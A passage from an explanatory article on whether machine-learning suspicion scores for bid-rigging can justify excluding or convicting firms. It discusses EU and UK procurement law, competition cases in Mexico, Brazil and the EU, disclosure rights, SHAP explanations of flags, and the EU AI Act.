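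An earlier ruling, *Specializuotas transportas* (C-531/16), dealt with linked companies that bid against each other for a Lithuanian waste contract. The court accepted that a buyer could rely on indirect evidence if it was objective and consistent and the bidders had a chance to rebut it. A suspicion score is objective in the sense that the same bids always produce the same score, but whether a firm can rebut it depends on what the buyer discloses.

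A flag alone shouldn't meet the test, though nobody seems to have brought such a case to the Court of Justice. The buyer needs indications that a particular firm made an agreement, but most classifiers flag whole tenders and don't distinguish cartel members from other bidders. Most flags may also be wrong. If each of the 1,387 tenders that the ensemble wrongly flagged in the earlier example had four bidders, a buyer that excluded every bidder in those tenders would reject more than 5,500 honest bids.

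The directive's main remedy for excluded firms suits guilty firms better than innocent ones. Under Article 57(6), a firm can regain access by showing that it has paid or promised compensation, explained the facts to investigators and taken steps to prevent further misconduct. An innocent firm has no misconduct to explain or compensate for, so it must challenge the indications of collusion. It might produce its cost calculations or its asphalt supplier's invoices, but it may have only days before the buyer awards the contract.

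Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, a buyer may exclude a firm if it considers that the firm has taken part in an anti-competitive agreement and that the circumstances are continuing or likely to recur. It must first let the firm make its case. This wording seems somewhat stricter, because the buyer must believe that the infringement took place, not just that there are indications of it. A buyer that knew only 23% of its flags were correct could hardly believe that any particular flagged firm had colluded.

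Excluding a firm should require a higher standard than raiding it, because a raid produces evidence that can clear or convict the firm and exclusion produces none. The Brazilian firms that Szerman studied lost almost half of their jobs after buyers could no longer hire them. Before the award, a buyer can make better use of a flag by sending it to the competition authority, as the Spanish buyers in the food cases did with their own suspicions.

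### Proving an infringement

Pachnou and Westrik, in *Developments in Cartel Screening*, write that infringement decisions rarely rest on screening results alone. The best-known exception comes from Mexico. The country's social security institute complained to the competition authority about its tenders for insulin and intravenous solutions between 2003 and 2006. The authority used several screens on the institute's data and found that:

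- winning prices were identical in different tenders and the winners took turns;
- the bidders' market shares were similar and converged over time;
- prices did not seem to follow costs;
- when a new competitor entered, prices fell and bids spread out.

The authority fined Baxter, Fresenius, Eli Lilly and Pisa. It also had some evidence that people at the companies knew each other, travelled together and communicated, but the OECD describes the case as based on the economic evidence. Mexico's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2015.

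The new competitor's entry is probably the most persuasive item on the list. If low costs or a standard product had explained the identical prices, one more bidder should not have changed them so much. The authority had in effect tested an innocent explanation and rejected it. A classifier does not test such explanations, and its training examples may not include any with the relevant innocent feature.

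In the 1993 *Wood pulp* case, the EU Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove collusion only if nothing else can plausibly explain them. It annulled most of the European Commission's decision because the way the pulp market worked offered another explanation.

CADE applies nearly the same rule. According to a legal opinion published by CADE (2025), indirect evidence alone can support a conviction, but only if it leads unequivocally to that conclusion and no other plausible explanation exists. The case concerned a Brazilian court's 2013 tender for network cabling. Four companies submitted price quotes with similar formatting and the same arithmetical error, and then hardly competed in the auction.

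CADE's investigators recommended closing the case, although it looks like a textbook cartel. A freelance consultant testified that he had filled in a spreadsheet and given it to each of the four companies separately, hoping for work as a subcontractor. The companies said they had then set their prices independently. The investigators could not rule out collusion, but they found no other evidence of it. The legal opinion supported their recommendation.

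If one witness can explain away an identical arithmetical error, a shared asphalt plant should be able to explain away a low coefficient of variation. The case also shows how long such a defence can take to succeed, since CADE opened its proceedings in 2021 and the opinion dates from September 2025.

Criminal courts require even stronger proof. The OECD notes that their standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt or something close to it, so direct evidence of an agreement is more important, although they also accept indirect evidence. In Brazil, an individual convicted of taking part in a cartel can go to prison for up to five years.

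In theory, a very high score could meet even that standard. At 5% prevalence and with the rescaling described earlier, a score of 0.997 corresponds to a 94% probability of collusion. But this depends on perfect calibration at the top of the scale. If 98% of the test cases with that score were collusive, instead of 99.7%, the probability would be 71%. Telling 98% from 99.7% would take hundreds of test cases with scores that high, and Huber and Imhof had 584 tenders in total.

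### What the accused firm needs to see

A firm can't respond to a score without knowing how the authority arrived at it. The leading case on this comes from merger control. In 2013 the Commission blocked the parcel company UPS from buying its rival TNT, relying partly on an econometric model of how prices depend on the number of competitors. UPS had seen one version of the model during the procedure, but the Commission used a different one in its decision.

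The General Court annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice confirmed this in *UPS v Commission* (C-265/17 P). UPS only had to show "even a slight chance" that it could have defended itself better if it had known the details, not that the outcome would have been different. The OECD argues that the same reasoning applies to cartels, because the court based it on the general rights of the defence.

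For a classifier, the defence would need at least four things:

- **The inputs.** These include the screens, the bids behind them and the treatment of missing data. A firm might discover that the number of bids raised its score, as in the tests on incomplete cartels.
- **The training data.** If none of the competitive examples came from a market with price limits, a firm bidding under such limits has a strong argument.
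- **The error rates.** Both rates matter, measured on cartels left out of training and in markets like the firm's own. An accuracy of 90% on familiar cases would be little help.
- **The reasons for this flag.** The firm has to know which features of its own bids to explain.

A written description of a classifier may not be enough for a firm to contest a flag. The OECD says that a proper defence arguably requires access to the code and the underlying data. In one Okinawan market, adding training data from other countries more than doubled an ensemble's false positive rate, and only someone who could retrain the model would notice how much a flag depended on that choice.

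Disclosing a classifier's code and training data conflicts with the secrecy that many authorities want. The data may contain other firms' confidential bids, and a cartel that had the code could test its cover bids against it. The OECD suggests disclosing such material only to a restricted circle of people with specific duties of confidentiality. This protects the data better than the method, because an economist who has studied the classifier for one client will still know how it works when advising another.

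Secrecy is easier to defend at the start of a case. Michelin learned many details of the Commission's text search only through its lawsuit. According to EUR-Lex, Michelin asked the court in that case to make the Commission produce the evidence behind the raid.

An authority can also avoid most disclosure by using the classifier only to decide where to look. According to the OECD, the right to see the method arises when the screening results support the final decision. If investigators find incriminating messages in a raid, they can leave the score out of the case. Leaving it out protects the firm from a conviction based on a score, but it also means no court examines the classifier. Firms that the authority raids and then clears may never learn why it chose them.

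### What a SHAP value explains

SHAP values can explain a particular flag. Hermstrüwer and Imhof use them because an agency must be able to explain and defend its screening decisions. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Here it divides the difference between a case's result and the average result among the screens. Each screen's share is its SHAP value, which is the average change in the result when that screen's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the screens' values could become known.

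If the calculation treats the screens as independent, each screen's SHAP value in the earlier two-screen formula is its weight multiplied by the difference between the tender's value and the average for all 584 Swiss tenders. The table compares tender A, which looks rigged, with the honest tender in which four firms bought asphalt from the same plant.

| | Tender A | Honest asphalt tender |
|---|---|---|
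| Result for an average tender | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Effect of the normalized distance | +0.45 | −1.07 |
| Effect of the coefficient of variation | +1.65 | +1.59 |
| Sum (z) | 1.83 | 0.25 |
| Suspicion score | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The firms in the asphalt tender would learn that the narrow spread of their bids was the only reason they were flagged, and that the gap between the two lowest bids counted in their favour. They would then know to explain the spread, which the invoices from the asphalt plant would do.

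But the SHAP values don't contain that explanation, because they describe how the classifier used the bids, and the classifier has no information about the plant. The coefficient of variation raises z by about the same amount in both tenders, although one is honest and the other may not be. SHAP values also can't show whether a narrow spread should count as suspicious in this market.

The effects also depend on the comparison group. When the baseline is competitive Okinawan tenders, whose coefficient of variation averages 4.6%, the effect of the narrow spread falls from 1.59 to 0.93. The spread then looks less remarkable, even though the score stays at 0.56. An authority should therefore say which baseline it used.

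When several screens carry the same information, as they do in the Swiss data, SHAP divides the credit among them, so each can look unimportant. Even if a firm explained away one screen, the classifier might still flag it through the others for the same underlying reason.

### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

The AI Act mostly doesn't apply to classifiers that assess companies. As adopted in 2024, its ban on predicting crime covers assessments of "natural persons" (human beings) that rest solely on profiling or personality traits. Its preamble excludes from the ban tools that use suspicious transactions to assess the risk of financial fraud by companies, and a bid-rigging classifier does something similar.

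The Act also lists some law-enforcement tools as high-risk, but the categories closest to collusion classifiers again concern people. They cover tools that estimate a person's risk of offending or profile people during criminal investigations. A classifier could fall into this group if a prosecutor used it to rank individual managers. Sole traders are a harder case because the firm and the person are the same.

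One category covers tools that law-enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, whoever the suspect is. A classifier might fall into this category if a criminal investigator used it to decide how far to trust a witness's account of a cartel, but not if it only chooses tenders to investigate.

The Act gives people a right to an explanation only for decisions based on certain high-risk systems, so a construction company that wants to know why a classifier flagged it will usually have to rely on the general rights of the defence, as UPS did.

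### Should a score count as evidence?

The case for using scores is strongest when they support other evidence. Suppose investigators find a document that is 20 times as likely to exist if the firms colluded as if they didn't. At 5% prevalence, the document alone raises the probability of collusion to 51%. If the ensemble has also flagged the tender, and the flag and the document don't share an innocent cause, the probability rises to 86%.

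A classifier also has an advantage over an experienced official's hunch, because anyone with labelled cases can measure how often it is wrong. The OECD thinks machine learning might make screening results more reliable and so more valuable as evidence, though this depends partly on whether authorities can present them clearly in court. If courts insisted on messages or confessions, cartels that left no records would be the least likely to be punished.

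Even supporters of these tools tend to want flags to carry little legal weight. Coglianese and Lai, in *Antitrust by Algorithm* (2022), argue that authorities should rely much more on machine learning, but mainly to monitor markets and find possible violations to investigate. Hermstrüwer and Imhof say that flags should lead to human review rather than automatic enforcement.

One objection is that a single flag is weak evidence even when the classifier performs as well as reported. The ensemble flags rigged tenders 5.7 times as often as honest ones. On a scale that European forensic scientists use for evidence such as fibres and glass, a ratio between 2 and 10 counts as "weak support". The ratio of 14 for groups of firms in Okinawa would count as "moderate". If an authority puts a flag before a court, it should present the ratio rather than the raw score, because a judge would naturally read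 a score of 0.86 as an 86% chance of guilt.

Some philosophers of law argue that statistics of this kind can't establish guilt, however strong they are. In their standard example, a stadium holds 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 bought tickets. A spectator chosen at random probably sneaked in, yet it seems wrong to hold that person liable for that reason alone. The example applies only partly to classifiers, because a score depends on the firm's own tenders and not just on how many others cheated. But it does apply to the prevalence of collusion, which enters the calculation even though it isn't evidence of what this firm did.

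A court also has to know whether the authority suspected the firm before or after the classifier scored its tender. If an authority screens 10,000 honest tenders and one in 1,000 scores above 0.99 by chance, ten will look very suspicious even though there is no cartel. Presenting one of these scores in court as confirmation of an earlier complaint would greatly exaggerate its weight.
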